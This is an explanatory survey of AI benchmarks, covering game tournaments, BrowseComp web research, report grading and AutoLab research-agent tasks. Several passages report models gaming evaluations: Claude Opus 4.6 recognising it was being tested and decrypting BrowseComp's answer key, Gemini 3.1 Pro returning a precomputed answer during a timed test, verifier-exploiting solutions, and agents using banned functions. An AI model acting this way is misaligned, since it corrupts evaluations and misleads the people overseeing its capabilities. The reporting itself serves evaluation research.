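The newer poker ratings record only who won each 100-hand match. This limits the influence of a few very large pots, but it also means that models get no extra credit for winning by more. In the early tournament, Grok 4 ranked third by big blinds won because it took so much from weak opponents, even though it won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents. Luck also narrows the gaps between ratings. The poker leader should win about 61% of its matches against the tenth-placed model, whereas the chess leader should score about 92% against its tenth-placed counterpart.

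### The equilibrium rating for Werewolf

Werewolf players win or lose as a team, and some roles win more often than others, so a model's raw win rate partly depends on its teammates and the roles it was assigned. Game Arena uses a method from *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which also warns that redundant data can bias Elo ratings.

The method treats the evaluation itself as a game for three players. Two of them each choose a model, A or B, and the third chooses a role $r$. If $v(A, r)$ is model A's win rate in that role, the payoffs are

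$$u_A = v(A, r) - v(B, r), \qquad u_B = -u_A, \qquad u_{\text{role}} = |u_A|$$

Suppose model A wins 60% of its games as the Seer and model B wins 45%, while both win 55% as ordinary villagers. The third player gets 0.15 for choosing the Seer and nothing for choosing the villager, so it favours roles in which the models' win rates differ.

A program then looks for a correlated equilibrium, which is a set of probabilities for the players' combined choices such that no player can expect to gain by deviating from its assigned choice. There may be many, so the program picks the one with the most evenly spread probabilities to keep a single noisy role from determining the ratings. It also adjusts the win rates for their uncertainty. A model's rating is its average payoff across opponents and roles, weighted by the equilibrium probabilities.

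No model can rate above zero in an exact equilibrium, because players would then gain by switching to that model. Gemini 3 Pro therefore came first with just 0.10%, and its interval includes zero. Gemini 3 Flash had −0.36%, GPT-5.2 had −1.12%, and GPT-5 mini was last of eight with −6.78%. These ratings are based on 31,472 games. An ordinary Elo rating, which is a simpler method, put the eight models in the same order. All eight models date from early 2026 or before. The ten games in the November standings do not include Werewolf.

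### Winning because others break the rules

A player can also win because an opponent makes an illegal move. If two models play equally well but one forfeits 20% of its games through illegal moves, the other wins those games and half of the rest, or 60% in total. That gives it a 70-point Elo lead without any advantage in strategy.

In a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 matches. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses these matches and concludes that the rankings are much more valid for some games than for others. The results were fairly easy to interpret in Colonel Blotto, where players secretly divide troops between battlefields, and in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where they choose whether to cooperate. In Codenames, a team game of one-word clues, the rankings reflected a mix of strategic skill and the ability to follow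 the rules.

The worst problem was in Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf, where a small group of models made unusually many errors and skewed the overall results. An agent could rise in the rankings by surviving other players' mistakes, so a high rank was weak evidence that it could deceive others or detect deception. The organisers have since released a fixed set of strong opponents with low error rates, which anyone can use to test a new agent.

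*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* offers another remedy. It models the chance that a game ends early through invalid moves or timeouts separately from the chance of winning a game that is played to the end. This separation would be useful for Game Arena's early chess results, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 consistently needed more than five retries per game, while the best Gemini models needed fewer than one retry every five games.

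### An invented card game

A lot has been written online about chess, poker and Werewolf, so a model may recall a good move instead of working it out. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues noticed that the models all favoured the Sicilian Defence, a famous chess opening. They ran a second tournament with games starting from 20 of the most popular openings and got nearly the same ranking, but those openings were probably in the models' training data too.

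*Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) introduces TCG-Bench, a new card game in which two players start with 10 life points each and try to reduce each other's to zero. The rules and software are public, but the 30 cards used for testing are secret. A model reads what the cards do when it plays, but it can't have read advice beforehand on how to combine them. If the cards leak, the researchers can replace them and keep the rules and software. They may need to, because testing a commercial model over the internet sends the card descriptions to its developer.

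To find out how much exposure matters, Alrashed and colleagues trained a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on a mixture that included 2,000 examples from expert games. Its win rate rose from 16% to 30%. They attribute the rise to contamination, but part of it may come from the model learning the answer format. The harness replaces any move it can't parse with a random one, and a more lenient parser raised another model's win rate from about 20% to 33% without additional training.

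The opponent in TCG-Bench is a simple program that plays out a number of random games for each legal move, then picks the move that won most often. With one random game per move, the 17 language models tested beat the program 36% of the time on average. With 1,000, they beat it only 2.5% of the time. Testers can therefore make the benchmark harder as models improve by raising the number of random games. The models tested were mostly small or mid-sized ones from 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

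### Chess engines and poker programs

Specialised programs play the famous games better than language models do. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* stated in August 2025 that Stockfish, a chess engine, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". Stockfish examines millions of positions per second, while a language model reasons in text about only a few.

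Game Arena's current ratings come from games between language models, so they can't show how far the gap has closed. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 1,648 is not comparable with the same rating for a human player or an engine. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have matched models against Stockfish at several skill levels to connect the scales, but they warn that the connection is less reliable outside the range of those levels.

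Computers have solved two of the other games, checkers in 2007 and Four in a Row in 1988, so models can be compared with perfect play. With perfect play, checkers is a draw and the first player always wins Four in a Row. Since Game Arena has models swap sides, perfect players would all have the same rating. In November the ratings spanned 1,375 points in checkers and 995 in Four in a Row, so most models are still far from perfect at both games.

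The poker program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in work published in 2018. Game theory offers a way to test models without a match against such a program, because a perfectly balanced strategy can't lose money in the long run to any opponent if the players take turns in each seat. Four of the ten models in the early 2026 tournament lost money overall, so they were not playing such a strategy. Gemini 3 Pro folded its big blind to 44% of raises, including with many hands that poker-solving programs routinely play. GPT-5.2 won most of its matches against each opponent, but beating weaker players doesn't show that its strategy is sound.

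General models therefore still fall short of the best possible play in several games, although the leading ones now rival dedicated programs in classical planning. This doesn't show that they are poor strategists by human standards, since the best human chess players also lose to Stockfish. Game Arena's models also play without tools, so they can't write a search program to help them. A better test of strategic ability would have people of known strength play the models under the same rules, both in chess and in a game that is new to everyone. Alrashed and colleagues have not yet established a human baseline for their new game.

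## Finding obscure answers on the web in BrowseComp

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions cover subjects such as entertainment, science, history and politics (*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, 2025). Unlike chess or poker, BrowseComp has no opponent. It is difficult because each answer is somewhere among billions of web pages, and the question is worded so that an ordinary search won't find it.

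### Working backwards from a fact

The question writers started from a fact and worked back to a question. Suppose a writer comes across the Harrow Vale Band, an invented brass band, and asks:

*Which brass band, founded by mill workers in the 1890s, won a regional contest in the 1920s under a conductor who also published a book about bees?*

Anyone who has the name can check the clues in a few minutes. Someone who has only the question faces thousands of bands.

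Checking that an answer fits is easier than checking that nothing else does. Say there are 3,000 bands on record, and that 1 in 20 fits the first clue, 1 in 10 the second and 1 in 100 the third. If the clues are unrelated, the expected number of other bands that fit all three by chance is

$$3000 \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 0.15$$

which means a chance of about 14% that the question has a second right answer. The scorer would mark an agent wrong for finding it.

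OpenAI also confirmed that its existing models, including an early version of its Deep Research agent, could not answer the questions. Those models' low scores at launch therefore partly result from how OpenAI chose the questions.

### Scores since the launch

According to OpenAI's launch paper, GPT-4o scored 0.6% without web access and 1.9% with it, while the finished Deep Research agent scored 51.5%. To set a human baseline, question writers tried 1,255 of one another's questions without AI help. They gave up on 71% after about two hours. Their answers to the rest matched the reference 86% of the time, so they got about 25% right overall.

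By November 2025, Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* listed ChatGPT agent at 68.9%. The table gives some of the best scores since then. The figures for Claude Opus 5's team come from Anthropic, and those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The others come from Steel.dev and LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*, two sites that collect developers' results.

| 2026 | System | Score | Tools and computation |
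|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 92.2% | Four agents in parallel |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | One agent with search, page reading and code, up to 10 million tokens |
| July | Claude Opus 5 team | 93.6% | Ten agents, up to 1 million tokens each, pre-release version |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | One agent, best score at any effort setting |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1% | Up to 500 steps, older material condensed at 200,000 tokens |
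| November | LongCat-2.5 | 91.9% | Search and page reading only, up to 1,024 rounds |

Each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the four single-agent scores are too close to rank. BrowseComp is near saturation, and some of the remaining errors may come from questions with a second correct answer or an incorrect reference answer.

These models do far better on this task than the people OpenAI tested, but the models and the people worked under very different limits. Ten million tokens is roughly 7.5 million words, which would take a person about 500 hours to read.

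### What a correct answer requires

An agent first has to choose its searches. To find the brass band, it should probably start with the bee book because that is the rarest clue. The search engine also matters. OpenRouter ran the same models with four search providers and different numbers of searches. Its best result in August 2026 was 89.0%, from Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and up to 25 turns.

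Persistence depends heavily on the harness. Steel.dev lists Qwen3.5 at 78.6% when the harness discards old history once it gets too long, and at 69.0% when it condenses the history with a simple method. AREX-2, with only 27 billion parameters, reached 84.0% with up to 1,500 turns, about the same as the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. A team of ten Opus 5 agents had the same total token limit as the single agent, but scored about three points more than the best single-agent run. Anthropic reports that costs rose with the number of agents, so the team probably used more of the tokens it was allowed.

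The agent must also combine clues. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's first two searches used the ambassador clue, and the third used the Nobel Prize. The fourth combined both with the school and led to the right person. Over those four searches, the agent's stated confidence fell from 70% to 55%, even though it was getting closer to the answer.

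Finally, an agent has to decide when to stop searching. BrowseComp tests this only in part, because it scores a wrong answer no lower than a blank one. An agent that has found nothing therefore gets the best expected score by always guessing, which is bad practice for a researcher.

### Predicting failure halfway

Long searches are expensive, so it would help to know early which ones will fail. In August 2026 Li and colleagues tested whether an agent's own uncertainty gives enough warning. They ran five models with publicly downloadable weights on 200 BrowseComp questions and two other benchmarks, with eight runs per question. At each step the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also calculated uncertainty from the model's token probabilities.

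They scored each measure by its AUROC. For stated confidence $c$, this is the chance that a failed run has lower confidence than a successful one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr[c_{\text{fail}} < c_{\text{success}}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[c_{\text{fail}} = c_{\text{success}}]$$

On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect warning scores 1, stated confidence scored an average of 0.85 at the end of a run. Halfway through, no measure averaged more than 0.60.

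An early alarm would therefore be almost useless. If a harness flagged every run in which the agent's confidence was below 90% at the halfway point, it would catch 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs would fail, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end of the run, the same rule catches 76% of failures, and 88% of the runs it flags are failures. Restarting after a low-confidence answer also worked better than interrupting the agent midway, for a similar number of steps.

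Li and colleagues think early confidence is a poor guide to success because agents keep changing direction. They detected at least one change in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence had almost no correlation with success before the last change, but the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps afterwards. Those steps also come later in the run, when the agent has more evidence, so the change of direction may not have caused the rise. On coding tasks, where agents change direction less often, confidence in the middle of a run was a better guide. This fits their explanation, but an agent could also learn that it is failing from the error messages that faulty code produces.

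The researchers used only open-weight models because some of the measures require token probabilities, which commercial providers don't release. Their agents could make at most 80 tool calls and got 32% of the BrowseComp questions right on average. Agents that score above 90% may fail in different ways. Measuring stated confidence doesn't require token probabilities, so that part of the experiment could be repeated with the leading models.

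### Changing pages and leaked answers

Scores from searching the live web are hard to reproduce. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) points out that third parties control which pages a search covers, how it ranks them and whether the evidence is still online. If the only page about the conductor's bee book disappears, the same agent may fail a question it answered a month earlier.

Answers can also leak during the search. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage, from mildest to most severe: search results that point to a benchmark's files, pages that contain the question or its source without the answer, and pages that also contain the answer. On MedMCQA, an older medical benchmark, an agent found pages with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. The researchers estimate that leakage raised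 scores by up to 4% across six benchmarks. They tested medical questions, so the figure may differ for BrowseComp.

OpenAI encrypts BrowseComp's published answers, which should prevent an agent from reading them by accident. In March 2026, however, OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) recorded that the model had suspected it was being tested, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 later recognised Vending-Bench 2, but that benchmark had no answer key to find.

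Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions of various kinds in Opus 4.6's multi-agent run, blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, so its score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. The case matters more as evidence that encryption alone won't keep a capable agent away from the answers. For Opus 5, Anthropic scanned the multi-agent runs afterwards and counted any flagged answer as wrong, which works only if the scan catches the leak.

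Testing can also change the web. A forum thread, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, quotes Anthropic's finding that some shopping sites turn search queries into permanent pages. An agent's searches can therefore leave clues for later agents that try the same question.

### Searching a fixed collection

One remedy is to give every agent the same stored pages. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) provides a collection that includes the evidence for each question along with misleading documents. Researchers can change only the search tool or only the model to find out which one caused a failure. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* introduces a version with a much larger collection, taken from Wikipedia. *CORE* (2026), which presents a new search method, uses both versions and a third based on ClimbMix, a large set of web text.

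| Version | Questions | Documents | Standard error at a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | Live web | 1.1 points |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 100,195 | 1.4 points |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 232 | 25,587,229 | 2.6 points |
| BrowseComp-Plus on ClimbMix | 57 | 553,240,576 | 5.3 points |

The versions with larger collections have fewer questions, so their scores are less precise. A larger collection isn't necessarily harder to search, because it can also contain more relevant documents. The ClimbMix version lists about 117 relevant documents per question, while the Wikipedia version lists fewer than two.

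Using a fixed collection of web pages keeps the pages from changing and stops an agent from looking up the answers during the test. It can't remove answers a model learned in training, and it doesn't test whether an agent can cope with the live web.

### Grading a written report

People who ask for research often want a report that weighs evidence, not a single name. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, test this with 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria written by people. Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$ from −5 to 5, with negative weights for errors. An automatic grader, itself a language model, sets $m_i$ to 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

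$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

For example, a report on heat pumps might earn all 5 points for estimating running costs, 1.5 of 3 points for a vague mention of noise rules, and none of the 2 points for a clear summary. Its score would be 6.5 out of 10, or 65%. If the report also recommended an unsafe installation, which has a weight of −4, the score would fall to 25%.

Google's Deep Research agent scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. In about half of the failures, the agent missed a point that the request only implied or failed to connect sources. Sharma and colleagues attribute these failures to fundamental limits of the architecture, but three products from 2025 are too little evidence for that claim.

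To check the automatic graders, nine people graded 303 reports. The researchers measured agreement with macro F1, which penalises both missed and false verdicts and averages the result over the possible verdicts, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The automatic graders scored 0.72 to 0.76 when a criterion was either met or unmet, but 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also give half marks. Agreement on met or unmet fell by about 20 points when a language model rewrote the criteria at greater length.

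A grader's agreement with people is evidence of its accuracy only if the people are right. The "experts" in *ResearchRubrics* had strong science or engineering backgrounds and chose familiar subjects, but were not specialists in each topic. *DEER* (2025) warns that both non-specialists and automatic graders can miss subtle errors that a specialist would notice.

Automatic graders are also least consistent when judging critical analysis, the part closest to research. In a test of 65 questions about AI research, *Autorubric* (2026) found that graders disagreed with one another on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of those about listing items or going into depth. For DRACO, another report benchmark, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) cites a finding that changing the grader moves scores by 10 to 25 points but does not change the ranking.

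Comparing whole reports avoids some of these problems. The automatic evaluator in *CompareDR* (2026) agreed with 69 of 80 human preferences between reports, or 86%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 77% to 92%.

BrowseComp leaves out most of what happens before and after a search. The agent is given a question that it knows has an answer, and it doesn't have to explain how strong the evidence is or what to do when good sources conflict. Report benchmarks cover some of this, but they use criteria written in advance, so a report gets no credit for an important point that isn't in the criteria. Longer reports tended to score somewhat higher in *ResearchRubrics*, perhaps because they cover more criteria, although a busy reader might prefer a shorter one. An agent can do well on either kind of benchmark without running an experiment to find out something that nobody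 has written down.

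## Running long experiments in AutoLab and AutoResearchEval

In AutoLab, released in June 2026, an agent has to find something out by experiment, whereas a BrowseComp agent looks for an answer that somebody has already published. The AutoLab agent starts with working code, a number to improve and 2 to 12 hours on a computer. It changes the code, measures the effect and decides what to try next, as often as it can before the time runs out.

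*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 such tasks from engineers and researchers who had encountered them in their own work. In 15 of them, the agent speeds up ordinary software such as sorting or text search. Ten are puzzles, seven involve training or running AI models, and four require writing fast CUDA programs for graphics processors. AutoResearchEval, from August 2026, uses the same tasks to study how agents work as well as how good their final results are.

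### One task from start to score

One AutoLab task is to speed up attention, the calculation by which a language model weighs each token in a text against the others. For 4,096 tokens this means almost 17 million weights, and the starting program takes about 0.75 seconds. The agent has two hours to write a faster version in C without storing all the weights at once. It can time its program with a local script at any time, but a separate program, the verifier, determines the final score using inputs the agent hasn't seen.

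An expert's solution, also hidden from the agent, takes 0.10 seconds. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.6 went through 44 rounds of changes and measurements in about 40 minutes and got down to 0.018 seconds. If $m_B$ is the starting time, $m_R$ the expert's time and $m$ the agent's, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log(m_B/m)}{\log(m_B/m_R)}$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. This gives Opus 4.6 about 0.93. Matching the expert earns 0.5, each halving of the time adds 0.17, and full marks require a program about 56 times as fast as the original.

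AutoLab uses this formula where improvements can be very large. Most of the puzzles and all the model-training tasks use a linear scale instead, which usually runs from 0 at the starting result to 1 at the expert's. A score of 0.5 therefore means matching the expert on some tasks and getting halfway from the starting result to the expert's on others. The expert solutions would average roughly 0.7 across the 36 tasks, so 0.7 is a better comparison for a model's average than 1.

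### Failures that were not about coding

Xu and colleagues tested 17 models, with three runs per task. Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68 and led in all four categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 0.50 and Kimi K2.6 third with 0.46, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.36. Opus 4.6's average was close to the experts', but its scores varied widely between tasks. It far outscored the expert on some tasks and scored zero in all three runs of a signal-processing task on which the other ten leading models all made progress.

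Those 11 models scored zero in 302 of their 1,188 runs, and Xu and colleagues inspected every one. Some agents had failed to improve the code, but many had managed their time badly. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent so long reasoning that it took fewer than ten actions before time ran out in 9 of its 12 CUDA runs. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted early, after very little exploration. A few agents broke explicit rules, for example by using banned functions. Bad judgement also lowered scores in runs that scored above zero. On the attention task, Qwen 3.6 Plus threw away a version better than the one it submitted because it wrongly concluded that the better version broke the rules.

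Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence predicts success better than the quality of the first attempt does. Models that took more steps tended to score higher, but the ability to find improvements could also lead a model to take more steps. In a more direct test, the researchers reran 25 tasks in a harness whose instructions told the model to keep optimising and not to submit its first working version. DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo V2.5 scored 0.13 and 0.20 higher than in the standard harness, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.03 lower. GPT-5.4's best score, 0.50, was in a lightweight harness without those instructions, where the other three models in the experiment fell to between 0.21 and 0.27. Early stopping alone therefore doesn't seem to explain GPT-5.4's low rank, although Xu and colleagues consider it the main cause.

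### Scoring the steps as well as the result

AutoLab is public, unlike the research tasks that laboratories use to test their own models, so other groups can rerun it. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on all 36 tasks between June and 10 July 2026, again with three runs per task. Every model used the Claude Code harness and saved its code after each round, so the researchers could also score the intermediate versions.

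| Model | Average score | Best of three runs | Share of peak score reached in first round | Share of peak score kept at the end | Scored rounds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 53.4% | 98.1% | 11.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 | 46.3% | 95.8% | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 45.3% | 95.9% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 | 83.7% | 98.8% | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.729 | 52.5% | 93.2% | 5.2 |
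| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 | 58.4% | 96.2% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 | 64.0% | 80.4% | 4.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro were tested in both studies and scored 0.15 and 0.12 higher here than in AutoLab. The harness was different, and the instructions may have been too. Li and colleagues write that they added only a record-keeping requirement, but the sample instruction in their appendix also tells agents to use the full time budget. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after 66 minutes on average.

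The researchers calculated three further measures from the saved versions. The first, solution framing, averages the agent's best score so far over rounds 1–5, 6–10 and 11–20, then averages the three results. An agent whose best score is 0.2 throughout the first range, 0.5 throughout the second and 0.8 throughout the third gets 0.5. An agent that reaches 0.8 in its first round gets 0.8, though both finish with a best score of 0.8.

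Execution is the share of rounds that produced working, correct code, with deductions for failed builds. It ranged only from 0.880 to 0.967, so the models could usually get their ideas to run. Feedback control measures how much of its best score an agent keeps and how quickly it recovers when a change makes things worse. On tasks that involve training or running models, execution averaged 0.985 but feedback control only 0.743, so agents usually produced working versions but often lost earlier gains. CUDA tasks had the lowest scores for framing (0.370) and execution (0.850).

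These names cover more than their formulas measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.920 on feedback control and GPT-5.5 scored 0.858, but Gemini averaged 2.5 scored rounds, so it had few chances to suffer a setback. When it did have one, it recovered less well than GPT-5.5. The framing score has a similar weakness, because an agent with a mediocre plan and excellent tuning can score as high as one with an excellent plan.

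### Variation between runs

The models' average scores differ by up to 0.237, but the scores for their best run out of three differ by at most 0.122. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the weaker models can find good solutions but do so less reliably. That is probably right, although taking the best of three also automatically favours erratic models. In practice, choosing the best run also requires a verifier, which many research problems lack.

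Variation between runs also makes the ranking less certain. In AutoLab, the standard deviation of a model's three scores on a task was typically about 0.15. If the same holds here, an average over 108 runs has a standard error of about 0.014, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.020. The averages for GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are within 0.030 of each other, too close to rank.

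### Misreading an experiment

DeepSeek V4 Pro's notes from one run show that it mistook a noisy test score for an improvement. The task was to choose up to 5,000 of 50,000 examples for training a small language model to follow instructions. The model trained on the agent's second selection got 52% of 50 test prompts right, compared with 48% for the original model. The standard error was about 7 points, so this was no evidence of improvement, but the agent spent six more rounds trying to reproduce or beat the result. When it switched to all 541 prompts, it found that training had been making the model worse.

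Its best submission trained on only eight examples and left the model's score at its original 47.3%. The submission still earned 0.93 because AutoLab's scale for this task runs from 38% to 48%. The expert's 48% is within one standard error of the original model's score. An agent can therefore earn a high score by correctly concluding that training does harm, but one that picked eight examples at the outset might score about as well without learning anything.

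In another experiment, each model wrote down lessons from one task before attempting others of the same type. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved the most. Its average score across 19 tasks rose by 0.093, and the number of runs in which it scored zero fell from 13 of 57 without the lessons to none with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell by 0.017, and one of its apparent successes was false. The task was to compute a file's digital fingerprint quickly, but the model calculated the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed test.

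### How the researchers judged novelty

Li and colleagues also examined whether the agents had invented anything. They took each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into eight categories based on the code changes and the agent's notes. The largest category, with 111 solutions, was combinations of known techniques. People then reviewed every solution that Opus 4.8 had labelled novel and kept the label for only three.

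In one of the three, Kimi K2.7 Code had to predict the next frames of a video of moving digits. It estimated how the picture was moving, shifted the pixels accordingly and corrected the remaining errors. Even this example's novelty is debatable, since estimating motion to predict video is an old idea. In the other two, GLM-5.2 produced a compact circuit and LongCat-2.0 found a few bits that could disable an image classifier.

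The count of three includes only clear cases and doesn't establish how often agents have new ideas. The rubric told Opus 4.8 to choose an ordinary category when in doubt, and nobody checked the solutions it had labelled ordinary. Even if specialists reviewed a random 50 of the other 249 solutions and found nothing new, as many as 6% of the 249, or about 15, could still contain new ideas. Choosing solutions by score also excludes original ideas that worked slightly less well than a standard method.

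The broader finding, that the best solutions mostly adapt known techniques, is much more reliable, because it would be false only if the judge had been wrong about many solutions. But it may reflect the tasks as much as the models, since most of the tasks have well-known methods that an engineer with a few hours would probably start with too. Li and colleagues did not apply the rubric to the experts' solutions, so there is no human rate for comparison.

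Opus 4.8 also classed 16 solutions as exploiting the test, eight of them by GPT-5.5. One Claude program inferred how the verifier generated its million pairs of strings, computed all the answers during the warm-up and scored 1.0. When Xu and colleagues built AutoLab, they used an agent to look for such shortcuts and fixed or removed the tasks where it found one. Some of the highest scores still reflect knowledge of the test rather than better code.

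### Caution in the model and in the procedure

Agents in long runs often make one small change after another. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, examined whether this comes from the model or from the procedure people impose on it. They had one agent design an unusual type of image-recognition network over about ten weeks, using about 2,400 hours of GPU time. The agent tested roughly 100 ideas, one at a time, keeping each change that improved on the best design so far and undoing the rest.

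The agent eventually gained 27 percentage points on the first set of images, 21 of them from the first idea it kept. Later in that phase it mostly adjusted settings, and only 6 of 29 attempts helped.

Any agent would look cautious under this procedure, which doesn't let it develop two designs side by side or combine two ideas that failed separately. When the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and encouraged it to change the code, the share of its proposals that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%. The model was the same, so the new conditions must have caused the shift. Its proposals then succeeded about as often as in the first phase overall (38% compared with 36%), but more often than in the unproductive stretch just before.

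Some of the caution seems to come from the model. After a bold idea failed, the agent went back to small changes for several rounds, even when the rules allowed another bold attempt. Near the end, it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another variation on the same design. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the caution to the procedure and the rest to the model, but they acknowledge that they can't determine the split from a single run. Doing so would require testing several models under several procedures on the same problem.

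Li and colleagues came closer to that experiment by having Claude Opus 4.8 revise the harness for LongCat-2.0 using three software tasks. The new harness prompts the agent to check after every five saved versions whether it is stuck and, if so, to try a larger change. LongCat-2.0's average on the remaining software tasks rose by 0.06, and GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 on tasks of this type, but neither gain clearly carried over to other types of task. Procedure therefore matters even when the model stays the same. But the new harness also protected the best version from later mistakes, so larger changes may account for only part of the gain.

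The researchers also erased agents' memories halfway through a run and compared the next version with the one the agent produced when it kept its memory. Memory usually helped, but in a few cases the agent did better without it because it was no longer following an earlier wrong conclusion.

### Why tokens are a better budget than hours

AutoLab sets its budgets in hours. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, argue for counting tokens instead, because the work done in an hour depends on the model's speed and how many agents run in parallel. In their system, one agent assigns experiments to a group of workers, and every agent starts each job with a fresh context that the harness prepares. With a budget of one billion tokens, a single worker took 98 hours to cut a program to 1,109 processor cycles, while fifteen workers reached 1,107 cycles in 15 hours. Over the same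 number of hours, the larger group would have used more than six times as many tokens. Counting steps is no better than counting hours, because a step can be one short reply or a long session.

The token budget can also change the ranking. On four large programming tasks, their system trailed its strongest rival at 175 million tokens but led at 700 million.

| Task | New system, 175 million | Best rival, 175 million | New system, 700 million | Best rival, 700 million |
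|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite libexpat in assembly language | 18.8 | 19.7 | 31.3 | 24.6 |
| Rewrite Git in Zig | 20.4 | 24.3 | 28.8 | 28.0 |
| Rewrite Dart in Haskell | 15.4 | 26.7 | 45.3 | 38.6 |
| Build a Lua compiler | 80.2 | 83.0 | 96.2 | 90.7 |

Each score comes from a single run, so chance may have a large effect. On the Dart task, the final scores with 1, 3, 7 and 15 workers were 14.8, 45.2, 18.1 and 38.1, which follow no obvious pattern. The cycle-cutting task is better evidence for the system itself, because all three of the system's runs with GPT-5.5 beat all nine runs by three rivals.

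Token budgets have drawbacks too, partly because tokens vary in price. At the GPT-5.5 prices that Zhang and colleagues use, a million tokens of new output cost $30, while a million tokens that the model has recently read cost $0.50. A token count also leaves out the computing time for the experiments, which is substantial when the task is to train a model. Tokens are therefore a good budget for comparing methods that use the same model, but comparisons between models should also include cost in dollars and time in hours.

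Token counts also don't measure useful work. One run of a rival system called CORAL made its last improvement at 231 million tokens but continued to a billion. The agents used no tools in 98% of the last 1,500 sessions.

### At the ceiling

Large token budgets are informative only if the task leaves room to improve. On a popular puzzle about packing 26 circles, the results of four methods were within 0.0000000003 of one another by five million tokens. Beyond that point, the puzzle measures how fast a method reaches the ceiling and cannot show whether it would keep making progress on a harder problem.

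Some AutoLab tasks leave models little room to improve. When Li and colleagues looked for tasks on which every model could still improve, they excluded 13 of 32 because at least one model already averaged 0.95 or more. Eight of the 13 were puzzles. In one, the agent designs a network that sorts 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, and it earns full marks by matching the best known answer, 60. CUDA tasks leave more room, since the highest average on them was 0.617, by Claude Opus 4.7. All these runs predate the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they probably understate what agents could do by December 2026.

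### Short tests of research practice

An agent can do well on AutoLab without the everyday care that research requires, such as noticing when data look wrong. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) test for this care with AARRI-Bench, which has 82 tasks that nearly always take less than ten minutes. In one, the agent reviews a manuscript whose experimental results all end in the same decimal digits, a strong sign of fabrication. Of 16 combinations of model and harness, only Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code noticed the repeated digits. The same model missed them in two other harnesses. Another task tests whether an agent avoids re-proposing a rejected idea in different words.

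Opus 4.7 did best overall, solving 68.3% of the tasks in a simple harness called Mini-SWE-Agent and 62.2% in Claude Code. With 82 tasks, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap between them is weak evidence for the researchers' view that simpler harnesses suit strong models better.

Wang and colleagues chose tasks that they expected people to find easy and agents to get wrong, so the scores don't measure how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary research. The main results also include no human scores, so the claim that researchers would find these details obvious rests on the designers' experience.

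## Research benchmarks compared with real research work

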